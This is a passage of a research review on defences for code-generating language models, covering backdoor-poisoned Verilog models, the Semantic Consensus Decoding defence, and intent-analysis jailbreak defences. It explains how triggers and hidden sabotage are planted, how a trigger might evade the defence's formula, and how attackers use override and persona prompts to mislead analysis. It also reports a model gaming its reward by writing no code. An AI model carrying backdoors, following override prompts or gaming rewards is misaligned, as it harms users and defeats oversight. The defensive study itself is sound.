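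The argument is persuasive for code, but the experiments don't test it directly. Across six models, rules covering every type of threat cut the average severity of generated malware from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10, and the success rate of harmful commands from 67.4% to 43.6%. Removing the preamble from a narrower version of the rules barely changed the results, and harmful commands succeeded slightly less often without it. The strict choice may still matter, because the instructions for writing the rules contain the same principle, which probably remained in the text. A proper test would compare rules that demand refusal with rules that allow a safe substitute.

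Not every model followed the strict choice. Under one version of the rules, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful execution tasks, but 7.4% of the attacks succeeded. In nearly all the other cases, it attempted the task and failed. Some of those attempts may have been softened versions of the task, which the rules forbid, but the paper doesn't separate these from ordinary errors.

The strict rule seems to interfere little with harmless work, as the models refused an average of 0.14% of 731 harmless software tasks on safety grounds. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agents could still complete those tasks, and ordinary software maintenance rarely resembles an attack. Deciding to be strict is hardest for dual-use requests, which this test hardly covers.

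Dual-use requests are the main argument for partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced refusal-based training with a method that assesses the answer. It gives an example of two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. An earlier model, o3, fully answered the more neutral prompt and refused the other. Choosing strictly between full help and refusal based on a prompt's apparent intent can therefore give dangerous details to an attacker who words the request carefully and deny any help to an honest user who words it clumsily.

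The newer training gives each answer a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still score well. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give general guidance where details would be dangerous, and to refuse when it can't help safely. In a comparison of two models that differed only in this part of their training, the one trained with the newer method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on openly malicious ones.

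Yuan and colleagues agree that the model should refuse when a user states a clear intent to harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The two positions differ on requests whose purpose is unclear, where the right response may depend on what the model produces. A general explanation of how attackers steal passwords leaves an attacker with most of the work still to do, but a program that steals passwords from a test account may need only one changed line to work on a real one. When a model gives partial help with a code request, an explanation or a defensive tool is therefore safer than a disarmed copy of the requested program.

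Partial help is also hard to deliver reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on matched prompts that share a task but differ in apparent intention. It found that some models gave abstract answers that were still unsafe, and that a minor paraphrase could flip a model's behaviour. A rewriter could cause such a flip just by rewording the request. If the rewriter has softened the request, the model has to decide how much help is safe without seeing the original.

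## Can a system separate what the code must do from the rest of the request?

In requests for hardware code, a small trained model can usually separate what the code must do from the rest of the request. Two engineers rated 80% of one extractor's results as complete, and a defence built on it cut the success rate of attacks on poisoned models from about 90% to about 2%. But the extractor's definition of function excludes the user's purpose. The result also doesn't apply to malicious users, because the harm in their requests usually lies in the function, which a good extractor keeps.

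Semantic Consensus Decoding, which Yang and colleagues published in February 2026, is a defence based on side-by-side comparison. It gives the coding model both the user's own words and the extracted function, unlike a rewriter that neutralises a request's style.

### Would the testbench change?

Engineers check a Verilog design with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Yang and colleagues call a phrase functional if changing it would change the testbench, and non-functional otherwise. In a request for a secure 8-bit synchronous counter with clean code, "8-bit", "synchronous" and "counter" are functional, while "secure" and "clean code" are non-functional because the same tests would apply without them.

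This rule is more precise than the usual distinction between what a system does and how well it does it. *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) classified 530 requirements from 11 industrial specifications that the companies had labelled as non-functional or as matters of quality, and found that 75% described the system's behaviour. One example is a limit on response time, which is functional only if the testbench measures time, so the dividing line depends on which tests someone writes.

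In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) poisoned a model so that a certain word in the request made it produce a slower type of adder. The slower adder gives the same sums as a faster one, so a testbench that checks only sums passes both. An extractor that follows the testbench rule would therefore drop "fast" from an honest request for a fast adder, although that word determines which circuit the engineer needs. The examples in the Semantic Consensus Decoding paper remove "efficient", "robust" and "following industry standards" in the same way.

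### Training the extractor

Yang and colleagues started from a public collection of 27,000 requests paired with Verilog code. GPT-4o wrote a testbench for each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs whose code passed in simulation, about 12,000. Two Verilog engineers, each with more than five years' experience, wrote out the functional part of 100 requests by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o then did the same for each remaining request, using the three most similar hand-written extractions as examples. GPT-5 scored the results, and the researchers discarded the poor ones.

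This left 9,600 examples, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as 8,000. The researchers used them to train a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. The extractor learns only what a functional description of a circuit looks like and doesn't search for triggers, so in principle it can drop a trigger that nobody has seen before.

The tests may not show that the extractor can separate what the code must do from the rest of the request. The paper illustrates correct extraction with four sample requests, which together contain the triggers for all three attacks that the researchers later use to test the defence. If the training data included the same phrases, the extractor had already learned to remove them.

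Two professional engineers rated the extractor's output on 100 requests from two standard collections of Verilog tasks. They rated 80% as complete, 17% as partial and 3% as failed. Output counted as partial if it lost a minor functional detail or kept some non-functional text. Separate figures for these two errors would have been more useful, because a lost detail can produce the wrong circuit, while leftover text can let a trigger through.

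The failures had two main causes. Some phrases, such as "efficient implementation", could express either a general wish or a specific design constraint. Other requests used specialist terms missing from the training data. Both problems may be more common in industry, where Yang and colleagues expect requests to be longer and less tidy than those in the test collections.

### Combining the two predictions

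A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Semantic Consensus Decoding runs the coding model twice at each step. One run uses the full request and produces the scores l_full. The other uses the extracted function and produces l_key. The system then combines them:

l = l_key + w(D) × (l_full − l_key)

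D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of token scores, calculated over the whole vocabulary. The weight on the full request is w(D) = exp(−βD), where β sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows and is 1.5 by default.

If the two versions nearly agree and D is 0.1, then w is exp(−0.15), or about 0.86, so the combined scores keep about 86% of whatever the full request adds to the extraction. If D is 2, then w is exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the output depends almost entirely on the extraction. A trigger should produce a large D, because it raises the scores of malicious code in the full request but is missing from the extraction.

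An earlier defence, *CleanGen* (2024), also compares two sets of predictions, but they come from two models given the same text. When the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than a reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's choice. Semantic Consensus Decoding needs no second coding model, but it can suppress a trigger only if the extractor removes it.

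Extraction takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. Running the coding model twice would roughly double the computation for each token, but with several optimisations a model with seven billion parameters generated 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds. The defence also requires access to every token's score and control over which token comes next, so customers who receive only finished text from a hosted model can't use it.

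### Results on poisoned models

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, each with seven billion parameters. They poisoned 5% of the training data with one of three kinds of trigger: a meaningless token repeated several times, a harmless-looking sentence about correctness, or an adjective about security taken from Mankali and colleagues. The sabotage was a hidden register that copies the circuit's input, and code containing it still passes every test.

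The researchers then inserted the trigger into every request in two collections, VerilogEval (156 tasks) and ResBench (56 tasks). They counted an attack as successful if the hidden register appeared in the code. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged across the three models and three attacks.

| Defence | VerilogEval | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| Back-translation | 68.6 | 48.0 |
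| Deleting the five most suspicious tokens | 60.3 | 11.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 23.9 | 13.3 |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.16 | 1.39 |

For back-translation, GPT-5 translated each request into Chinese and back into English. For paraphrasing, it rewrote the request under an instruction to assume the original was unsafe. Paraphrasing worked worst against the adjective, where about half of the attacks still succeeded on VerilogEval. GPT-5 may have replaced the adjective with a synonym that also set off the sabotage, whereas an extractor removes the idea entirely.

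The 1.39% for ResBench is slightly too favourable. The CodeLlama results behind it match those the paper reports elsewhere for β = 2.5, a stricter setting than the default. With the default setting for all three models, the average is about 2.6%, still far below the other defences.

The defence also kept attack success low when the researchers varied the amount of poisoned data and the size of the model. When they poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder, average attack success with the defence stayed between 1.5% and 4.7%. It was also below 5% for the smallest and largest versions they tried, which have 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

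In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing separately on larger poisoned models that generate hardware code. Paraphrasing cut attack success from 94% to 37% on one model and from 96% to 40% on another. But on the first model, attacks involving one of the five types of circuit succeeded 80% of the time with or without paraphrasing. They suggest that some sabotage is triggered by a broader pattern of meaning rather than an exact word. If that pattern is the type of circuit the user wants, an extractor would keep it too.

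### Does the code still work?

The standard measure of working code here is Pass@1, the share of tasks where the model's first attempt passes the testbench. On VerilogEval, defended DeepSeek-Coder scored 42.5%, against 42.3% for a version trained on clean data. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 44.7% and 41.7%. By this measure, the defence did little or no harm to either model.

CodeLlama seems to have gained most, rising from 35.3% to 44.2%. But its scores with the defence fit totals of 132 tasks for one attack and 84 for the other two, and can't be percentages of 156 tasks, so the apparent improvement may come from leaving out some of the harder tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to cleaner and more focused requests, but these figures only weakly support that explanation.

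Pass@1 also can't detect the loss that extraction is most likely to cause. The extractor removes whatever doesn't affect the testbench, and Pass@1 uses a testbench to measure quality. If an engineer asked for a fast adder and got a slow but correct one, Pass@1 would count the result as a success.

This makes it hard to tell how much the comparison adds to the extraction. Yang and colleagues argue that discarding the non-functional text would lower quality, but they didn't test the extracted request alone. At β = 3, where the system relies much more on the extraction, Pass@1 on VerilogEval was at most 1.6 points lower than at the default setting. On these tasks, sending the coding model only the extraction might have worked nearly as well.

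A more extreme version of the defence replaced the extraction with the module header, the few lines that name a circuit and list its inputs and outputs. In tests at the default setting, no attack on Qwen2.5-Coder succeeded, but Pass@1 was only 17.1%, compared with 45.9% without a defence. The header often doesn't show what the circuit should do. For example, an adder and a multiplier can have the same inputs and outputs. Discarding more of a request leaves fewer places to hide a trigger, but discarding too much also removes information the model needs to write the right code.

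### The claimed limit on attackers

Yang and colleagues also present a proof that no trigger can have much effect, however strong. If a trigger adds Δ logits to a malicious token's score and D equals Δ, the part that survives the defence is Δ × exp(−βΔ). A stronger trigger adds more to the score but also reduces the weight the system gives the full request. The surviving part is at most 1/(βe), reached when Δ = 1/β. At the default setting, this limit is about 0.25 logits, enough to raise the odds of the malicious token by only 28%.

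The calculus is right, but the assumption that D equals Δ generally fails. D is an average over the whole vocabulary, and a trigger may need to change the scores of only a few tokens. If it raises one token's score by 10 logits in a vocabulary of 32,000 and leaves the others unchanged, D is 10 divided by the square root of 32,000, or about 0.056, which makes w about 0.92. About 9.2 of the 10 logits then remain, roughly 37 times the supposed maximum. This result is calculated from the paper's formula, and nobody has reported an attack that achieves it.

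D can also be large when nothing is wrong. Adding the same amount to every logit in one set leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. But if the two sets of logits are otherwise equal, this raises D by the full amount. The system would then treat a full request as suspect even though it leads to exactly the same code as the extraction. Yang and colleagues don't report the values of D in their experiments, so it is unclear how well D distinguishes triggers from harmless differences.

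Their results at a weaker setting also fit the limit poorly. At β = 0.5, the limit allows a trigger to add at most 0.74 logits, which would roughly double the odds of the malicious token. Yet attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 87.6% of the time on VerilogEval, barely below the 88.9% without a defence. Triggers left in the extraction can't explain this, because they would have survived at every setting, but attack success fell to 3.1% at β = 1.5.

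The low success rates at the default setting are still good evidence that the defence works against these three attacks. The rates are probably low because the triggers, or the shortening of the request, changed scores across much of the vocabulary. An attacker who can only add training examples may find it hard to produce a narrower effect. An attacker who supplies the whole model has more control over its scores and could train it with this defence in mind.

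### Triggers disguised as functional requirements

Even if D worked perfectly, the defence would depend on the trigger being outside the functional specification. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to keep it outside, partly because altering the function could make the code fail its tests. A functional trigger would also have to be rare enough to avoid accidental activation, but common enough in the training data for the model to learn it. Attackers can't control what their victims request, so an unusual combination of features might never come up.

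Other studies show that non-functional features of a prompt can affect the code a model writes. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack that uses style as the trigger. In one test, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of those without it.

A similar effect appeared in a model already in public use. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such topics, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An extractor that dropped the location might prevent this, whether or not anyone had planted the association.

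But the argument about failing tests rests on a confusion between the trigger and the sabotage. A testbench checks the finished circuit, so whether the code passes depends on how well the attacker has hidden the sabotage. The trigger can be something the user needs. Yang and colleagues cite the stable Pass@1 scores of poisoned models as support for their hypothesis, but those scores were predictable because the researchers had chosen triggers that don't affect function and sabotage that the tests can't detect.

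They also list the attack by Mankali and colleagues among those that consistently use non-functional triggers, but only some of its triggers are non-functional, including the adjective that they borrowed. Others are the name of a signal, or a circuit that responds to the falling edge of the clock. Both are functional by the testbench rule, since a testbench has to use the right names and timing. The model with the signal-name trigger still achieved 95% of the clean model's Pass@1. Mankali and colleagues demonstrate these attacks on individual designs and don't report how often the attacks succeed.

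An attacker can also choose a function that victims are almost certain to need. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned models that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. The trigger was the point where a program has to choose an encryption setting. In one attack, the insecure setting went from never being the top suggestion to always being it. This trigger is common and doesn't depend on how the victim words a request, so the arguments about rarity and unpredictable users don't apply.

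*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) includes a related attack with no planted trigger. Ordinary context, such as the lines that import a software library, is enough to make the model produce insecure code. Extraction would offer little protection against this attack, because the program may need the library to work.

Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew about the extractor could disguise a trigger as a functional requirement, such as a request for an extra debugging output. They didn't run such an attack. They describe their system as a first line of defence and recommend formal verification and a search for hidden circuitry after the design is complete.

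Another option is to repair the poisoned model, which avoids having to guess where the trigger is. In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) first train a trusted model on 5,000 clean examples. They then train the poisoned model on clean examples too, while making its predictions and internal states resemble the trusted model's. On one model, this cut attack success from 91% to 16%, and Pass@1 rose from 19.2% to 45.5%.

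The 16% isn't directly comparable with the 2% for Semantic Consensus Decoding. The model in the RTLGuard test was much more heavily poisoned, with sabotage in 8,000 of 10,000 training examples, and another language model judged whether attacks had succeeded. Repair also requires trusted data and access to the model's parameters, which a user of a hosted service wouldn't have.

### Why the result doesn't transfer to malicious users

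In all these experiments, the user was innocent and the harm came from the trigger. When the user is malicious, an accurately extracted function is usually still harmful, so the outcome depends on how the coding model responds to it.

Suppose a user asks for ransomware but describes it as a compliance tool. An accurate extraction would describe a program that finds files, encrypts them and displays a demand for payment. If the coding model refuses that description, its two sets of scores differ from the start of the reply. The system gives more weight to the extraction, so it probably refuses too. If the model accepts the description, both versions lead to the same program, and the system writes it.

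The defence therefore helps only when the coding model would refuse a request that states only what the code must do. Such refusals aren't reliable, since the small models that Chen and colleagues tested refused hardly any malware requests written as specifications.

The formula could even make a model less safe. The testbench rule treats purpose as non-functional, since the reason for wanting a program doesn't change the tests it has to pass. If the user in the folder-upload example admits that the files belong to someone else who hasn't agreed to the copying, then under this rule the extractor should drop the admission and return a description that also fits a backup tool. The coding model might refuse the full request but accept the extraction.

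The system would then treat the refusal as a sign of a trigger. If D were 2, it would discard 95% of the difference that the admission made to the scores, and the model would probably write the program. This follows from the formula, but nobody has tested this case, and Yang and colleagues didn't design their system for it.

When a user is malicious, an extraction of what the code must do is more useful as evidence for a safety check. It can expose a harmful function but can't remove it without changing the program the user asked for.

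## Does stating the purpose of a request first make refusals more reliable?

Stating the purpose first usually makes refusals of general harmful requests more reliable. Models refuse many more disguised requests when they first state what the user wants, and training them to do this strengthens the effect. The main weakness is that the model bases its statement on the attacker's text, which can distort the statement too. There is much less evidence of a benefit for malicious code requests.

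These defences keep the user's request and add a short statement of its purpose. In most of the studies, the attacker has hidden a harmful request inside a story, and a correct statement identifies that request. This is easier than working out a motive the user never mentioned, as the folder-upload example would require.

### Intention Analysis

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that several later studies use as a baseline. In the two-pass form, the model first receives the request with an instruction to identify the essential intention behind it, paying attention to safety, ethics and legality. The reply must begin with a fixed phrase, which keeps the model to this task. In the second pass, the model receives the request, its own statement of the intention and an instruction to answer within its safety policy.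 The one-pass form puts both instructions in a single prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two-pass form on eight models, using up to five kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.8% on the five models that resisted attacks poorly, and from 13.8% to 0.1% on the other three. The true success rates may be higher, because for most of the attacks a response counted as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, even if it would have apologised and then helped anyway.

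The one-pass form is faster, but its effectiveness depends more on the model. On one set of disguised requests, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 73.4% to 5.5%, while the two-pass form cut it to 0.3%. On ChatGLM-6B, a weaker model, one pass cut the rate from 45.8% to 39.0%, and two passes cut it to 6.1%. The one-pass form took about as long as answering with no defence, and the two-pass form took about 50% longer.

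### Why the statement might help

Models seem to identify hidden aims more reliably than they refuse harmful requests. On the same requests, most models identified over 90% of the hidden intentions, but without the defence they gave safe answers only about 30% of the time. Stating the aim first puts the harm in plain words alongside the disguised request.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Vicuna-13B paid less attention to the jailbreak text when it used the method. They conclude that the method works by weakening the model's tendency to follow that text. The evidence for this is limited, since Sorokoletova and colleagues found in their study of poems that attention patterns poorly predicted whether a model would refuse.

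In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' correct statements of purpose with a placeholder or random tokens. Attacks succeeded more often as the share of wrong statements rose, but even when every statement was wrong, the success rate stayed below 10% on the dataset they used. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the statement's content, such as the two-step format or the safety instruction in the second pass.

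A safety instruction alone doesn't explain the result either. Attacks on Vicuna-7B still succeeded 48.0% of the time on average when it received only a reminder to behave responsibly, and 48.6% when it only had to judge whether each request was harmful. With Intention Analysis, the figure was 2.9%.

A model can also correctly state that a user wants something harmful and then provide it. MPT-30B recognised nearly all the hidden intentions in one dataset but still gave harmful responses to about 19% of the requests. Vicuna-7B gave harmful responses to only 0.3%.

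### Training a model to find the hidden request

Intention Analysis relies on the model's existing skill at identifying a request's purpose. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, train that skill directly with a method called Intent-FT. They paired 100 disguised harmful requests with their plain versions. For each pair, a teacher model that could see both versions wrote an explanation leading from the disguised request to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. The researchers added 500 harmless requests with statements of purpose and ordinary answers, then trained the target model on the whole set.

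After training, the system adds a marker to every request so that the model begins by stating the request's purpose. These statements don't label the request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse an innocent user.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests using several attacks. In one, PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewords the request in response to the target model's replies. Another combines a template with a search of up to 200 steps. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

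| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeated rewording | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Template and search | 90 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Repeated rewording | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Template and search | 99 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Repeated rewording | 98 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Template and search | 63 | 48 | 0 |

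Intention Analysis did much worse here than in the original study, especially on Qwen. Training worked better in every row, although an attacker could still succeed fairly often by rewording the request. The table understates the remaining harm, because an attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4.1 judge gave the response 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. For GPT-4.1 mini with Intent-FT, the average score under repeated rewording was 6.5. The responses that didn't count as successes must therefore have averaged about 4, so many of them were probably partly harmful.

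Two further experiments suggest that the content of the statement does matter. In the first, Yeo and colleagues varied the number of harmful training examples. A model trained only on harmless examples learned to state a purpose but still complied with many attacks. Responses became less harmful as they added disguised harmful requests to the training data, and about 60 were enough for a strong defence. Stating a purpose is therefore of little use unless the model has also learned to recognise disguised harmful requests.

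In the second, they took reworded requests that had fully succeeded against the untrained models and gave them to those models again, along with the statements written by the trained ones. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted nearly all the attacks and Llama resisted many more than before, but Qwen improved less. An accurate statement can evidently help a model that didn't write it. A control with meaningless statements would have made this more convincing, since such statements also worked fairly well for Zhang and colleagues.

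None of this fully protects a model whose parameters are public. An attacker can change its hidden states to suppress refusals, and Intent-FT made this harder but did not prevent it. The stronger changes needed to overcome Intent-FT also made the models less accurate. On questions about dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 45.3%.

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) explores a way to avoid a separate analysis step. It trains models on trick questions unrelated to safety, where the right answer depends on noticing a hidden ambiguity or false premise.

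### Training a request check on purposes

A separate request check can also state the purpose before it gives a verdict. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a dataset for training such checks. They chose 1,275 prompts that earlier classifiers had rated borderline. For each prompt, human annotators wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and judged whether the request was harmful.

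People found this hard too. Two annotators judging the same prompt agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their verdicts matched the prompts' original labels 72% of the time. The purpose inferred from a difficult prompt is therefore often open to dispute.

Ferrao and colleagues used the dataset in four kinds of training:

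- **Imitation.** The check learns to reproduce the human statement and verdict.
- **Preference learning.** It learns to prefer the human statement to a wrong one generated by a model.
- **Distillation.** It learns from a larger model's written reasoning about the purpose.
- **Reinforcement learning.** It earns a reward for a correct verdict and, in the full version, for a statement that another model judges faithful to the human one.

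The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that were harmful. A perfect score is 1. Across five general safety benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.749 without training, 0.792 after imitation training and 0.836 after the full reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training, and the best existing safety classifier in the comparison scored 0.809.

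The most informative comparison is between two versions of the reinforcement learning. Both required the check to state a purpose, but only one rewarded it for doing so faithfully. That reward raised the average score from 0.818 to 0.836. Most of the gain came from a collection of real conversations and a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and their harmful counterparts. On the benchmark with many jailbreaks, the score fell from 0.871 to 0.863. Rewarding faithful statements may therefore do more to prevent needless refusals than to catch disguised attacks.

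The evidence for preference learning is weaker. The best version scored 0.812, but Ferrao and colleagues selected it from ten runs, using separate validation data. The ten runs averaged 0.795, barely above the 0.792 for imitation.

### When the request misleads the analysis

An attacker can use the request itself to tell the model how to analyse it. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with both forms of Intention Analysis. The one-pass prompt doesn't require the model to write out the intention. In the paper's example, the attacker told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and adopt an unrestricted persona, and the model went straight to a harmful answer.

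In the two-pass example, the model began its analysis correctly by stating what the user wanted. It was only asked to identify the intention, but it also produced the harmful text in the analysis, then refused in the second pass. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the system. If users see only the final answer, the harmful text never reaches them, but a system that displays or logs the analysis could leak it.

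These are single examples, but the wider results show the same weakness. On Qwen2.5 14B, attacks with long manipulative framing succeeded 22% to 24% of the time against the one-pass form and 12% to 13% against the two-pass form. Separating the analysis from the answer evidently helps, but the model still sees the manipulative framing during both steps.

Attackers can also mislead the analysis without giving it instructions, by rewording the request so that its purpose seems innocent. IntentPrompt, a 2025 attack, does this with descriptive rewording. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, a repeated-rewording attack beat plain Intention Analysis on 32% to 89% of requests.

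Training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ferrao and colleagues found that most of their imitation-trained check's errors on two sets of difficult prompts were harmful requests labelled safe. In many of these, the stated purpose repeated the attacker's cover story. About two-thirds of the errors on these sets were corrected by at least one of three more advanced training methods. The rest included disguised attacks and dual-use requests.

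On the real conversations, the imitation-trained check sometimes described an innocent purpose correctly but still flagged the request because of an alarming word. As with MPT-30B, a correct statement of the purpose didn't reliably determine the decision.

### Judging the statement without the disguise

One defence against manipulation is to have the model judge a request's purpose separately from the rest of its text. SAID (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which needs no extra training, first has the model reduce the request to a single sentence stating its purpose. If the request is long, the system splits it into sections and extracts a purpose from each, so that the model is less likely to miss a harmful passage inside a story. The system then adds a short phrase such as "Can I" before each purpose and sends the result back to the same model. If the model refuses any of them, the system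 refuses the whole request. Otherwise, the model answers the original request.

The jailbreak text can therefore influence the extraction but isn't present when the model judges the result. On Guanaco, a weakly protected model, responses to six kinds of attack had an average harmfulness of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 with no defence. Intention Analysis reduced this to 2.26 and SAID to 1.27. On Vicuna-7B, the two defences had almost the same scores, 1.06 and 1.05.

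SAID also reduced the quality of ordinary answers less than Intention Analysis did. Llama 2 7B scored 4.06 out of 5 for answer quality without a defence, 4.00 with SAID and 2.41 with Intention Analysis. A likely reason is that Intention Analysis puts a prompt about safety and ethics before every answer, whereas SAID lets the model answer accepted requests as usual.

The method fails if the extracted sentence omits the harm, because the model then answers the original request with its disguise intact. The judgement also depends heavily on wording. On Guanaco, the score for refusing harmful requests was 0.95 out of 1 with "Can I" in front of them, 0.40 with a longer phrase asking for an explanation, and 0.21 with a phrase that presented the request as part of a creative writing project. The phrase therefore has to be chosen carefully, and the best one differed between models.

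### Matching the request with the reply

A harmful reply often reveals what a disguised request was for. SENTINEL, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose in *Reactivating Alignment*, uses this to find the purpose while the model is still generating the reply. After every ten tokens, up to ten times, it looks for parts of the request and the reply that have similar meanings. If a user asks for a poem but the reply begins to describe how to make a weapon, the matching parts concern the weapon.

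The system divides both texts into short overlapping passages. It then gives each passage a weight, written p for those in the request and q for those in the reply, by minimising this quantity:

pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

D₁₂ contains the differences in meaning between passages in the request and passages in the reply, so minimising the first term favours close matches. D₁₁ and D₂₂ contain the differences within each text. Subtracting them favours a varied selection, which stops the system from putting all the weight on one matching pair. The number α, set to 0.25, controls how much this variety counts.

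The system removes low-weight words and measures how strongly the remaining text activates the model's internal refusal signal. If the signal is well above its usual level for harmless prompts, the system stops the reply.

In the main tests, on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 7.4% of the time with SENTINEL. Without it, some succeeded on 90% of requests. But with SENTINEL the models also refused 21% to 34% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 2% to 16% without it.

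Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat the matching step. They assumed an attacker with full access to Vicuna-7B, who ended the prompt with text designed to give the revealing words less weight than the irrelevant ones. When the attacker required only that the reply open agreeably, the added text reversed the ranking, but many replies became irrelevant or meaningless, and at most 6.7% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker also required the reply to stay on the harmful topic, the system again identified the revealing words almost perfectly, and at most 5.3% of attacks succeeded.

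In these tests, the attacker couldn't hide the purpose and still get a useful answer. But in the second version, the model's reply had to start with the harmful aim, which makes detection easier. Harmful intent may be harder to detect in code, since a harmful specification and the resulting program can both use neutral names. The matching parts would then look like ordinary software, although nobody has reported testing SENTINEL on such cases.

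Of the successors to Intention Analysis described so far, only SENTINEL was tested against an attack aimed specifically at its extraction step. Yeo and colleagues used searches that could adapt to the defended model's replies but didn't target its statement of purpose. SAID was tested against six existing attacks, and Ferrao and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts. All four sets of results concern general harmful text.

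### A model trained for code

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, apply a similar idea to coding models. Before each answer, their model writes an analysis, first of the user's intent and then of the relevant security rules. After this analysis, it refuses or helps with whatever part of the request is safe.

The model first learns from examples of this reasoning whose final answers have passed automatic checks, then trains on a larger set of tasks through reinforcement learning. A code scanner looks for vulnerabilities, a language model judges whether the answer helps an attacker, and tests check whether ordinary code works. In early attempts, the model learned to write no code at all, because that always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave refusals only 80% of the full reward on tasks that called for secure code.

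In tests of each stage on a model with 14 billion parameters, the clearest gains were for honest users. On one benchmark, the share of answers with no detected vulnerability rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. The model also refused fewer harmless security questions.

Refusal of malicious requests did not clearly improve. On a benchmark of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 99.1% of responses were safe before training and 96.2% after it. On requests written by university teams trying to break an earlier PurpCode model, the safe share rose from 96.1% to 96.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline on the first benchmark to randomness, since the original model left almost no room for improvement. About 29 more responses were unsafe after training, which is more than chance in the choice of requests would normally produce. However, a different training run might not produce the decline, and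 the larger version of the model improved slightly.

The larger PurpCode model, with 32 billion parameters, resisted many jailbreaks. Against one search-based attack, 95.7% of its responses were safe, compared with 14.1% for Qwen3-32B. But PurpCode started from a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, so this comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed. When an attacker spread the request over several turns, 87.8% of PurpCode's responses were safe, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues suggest that PurpCode did less well here because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests. They also changed the rules, examples and rewards together, so the results don't show how much analysing the user's intent helped.

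Results from general text may not apply to code generation. Young and Moody report that, on an unpublished benchmark, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for working code. The difference ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model that states that a request has a harmful purpose, and refuses to explain how to achieve it, might still write the program.

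Some coding requests also contain no harmful purpose to state. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes a collection of 1,377 prompts that look like ordinary developers' requests and mention no malicious aim, but can still lead a model to produce harmful code. An accurate statement of purpose would make these requests look safe. Another collection, ASTRA, presents 1,995 requests as security tests, compliance audits or research. ASTRA would be a harder and more relevant test of these defences, because the model would have to decide whether to believe the stated purpose.

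## Does checking the original request and a plain restatement together catch more attacks?

Checking the original request and the restatement together catches more attacks, at least when the attacks weren't designed to defeat the combination. In the main test, the combined check caught 98 of 100 attacks, while checking the original request alone caught 90. The combined check also flagged 21 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 12 for the original alone. These figures depend heavily on which model does the judging, and the restatement helps most when that model is weak.

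### How SpecReveal works

SpecReveal is a check aimed at malware requests written as engineering specifications. Chen and colleagues published it in October 2026, in the same paper as their SpecCloak attack.

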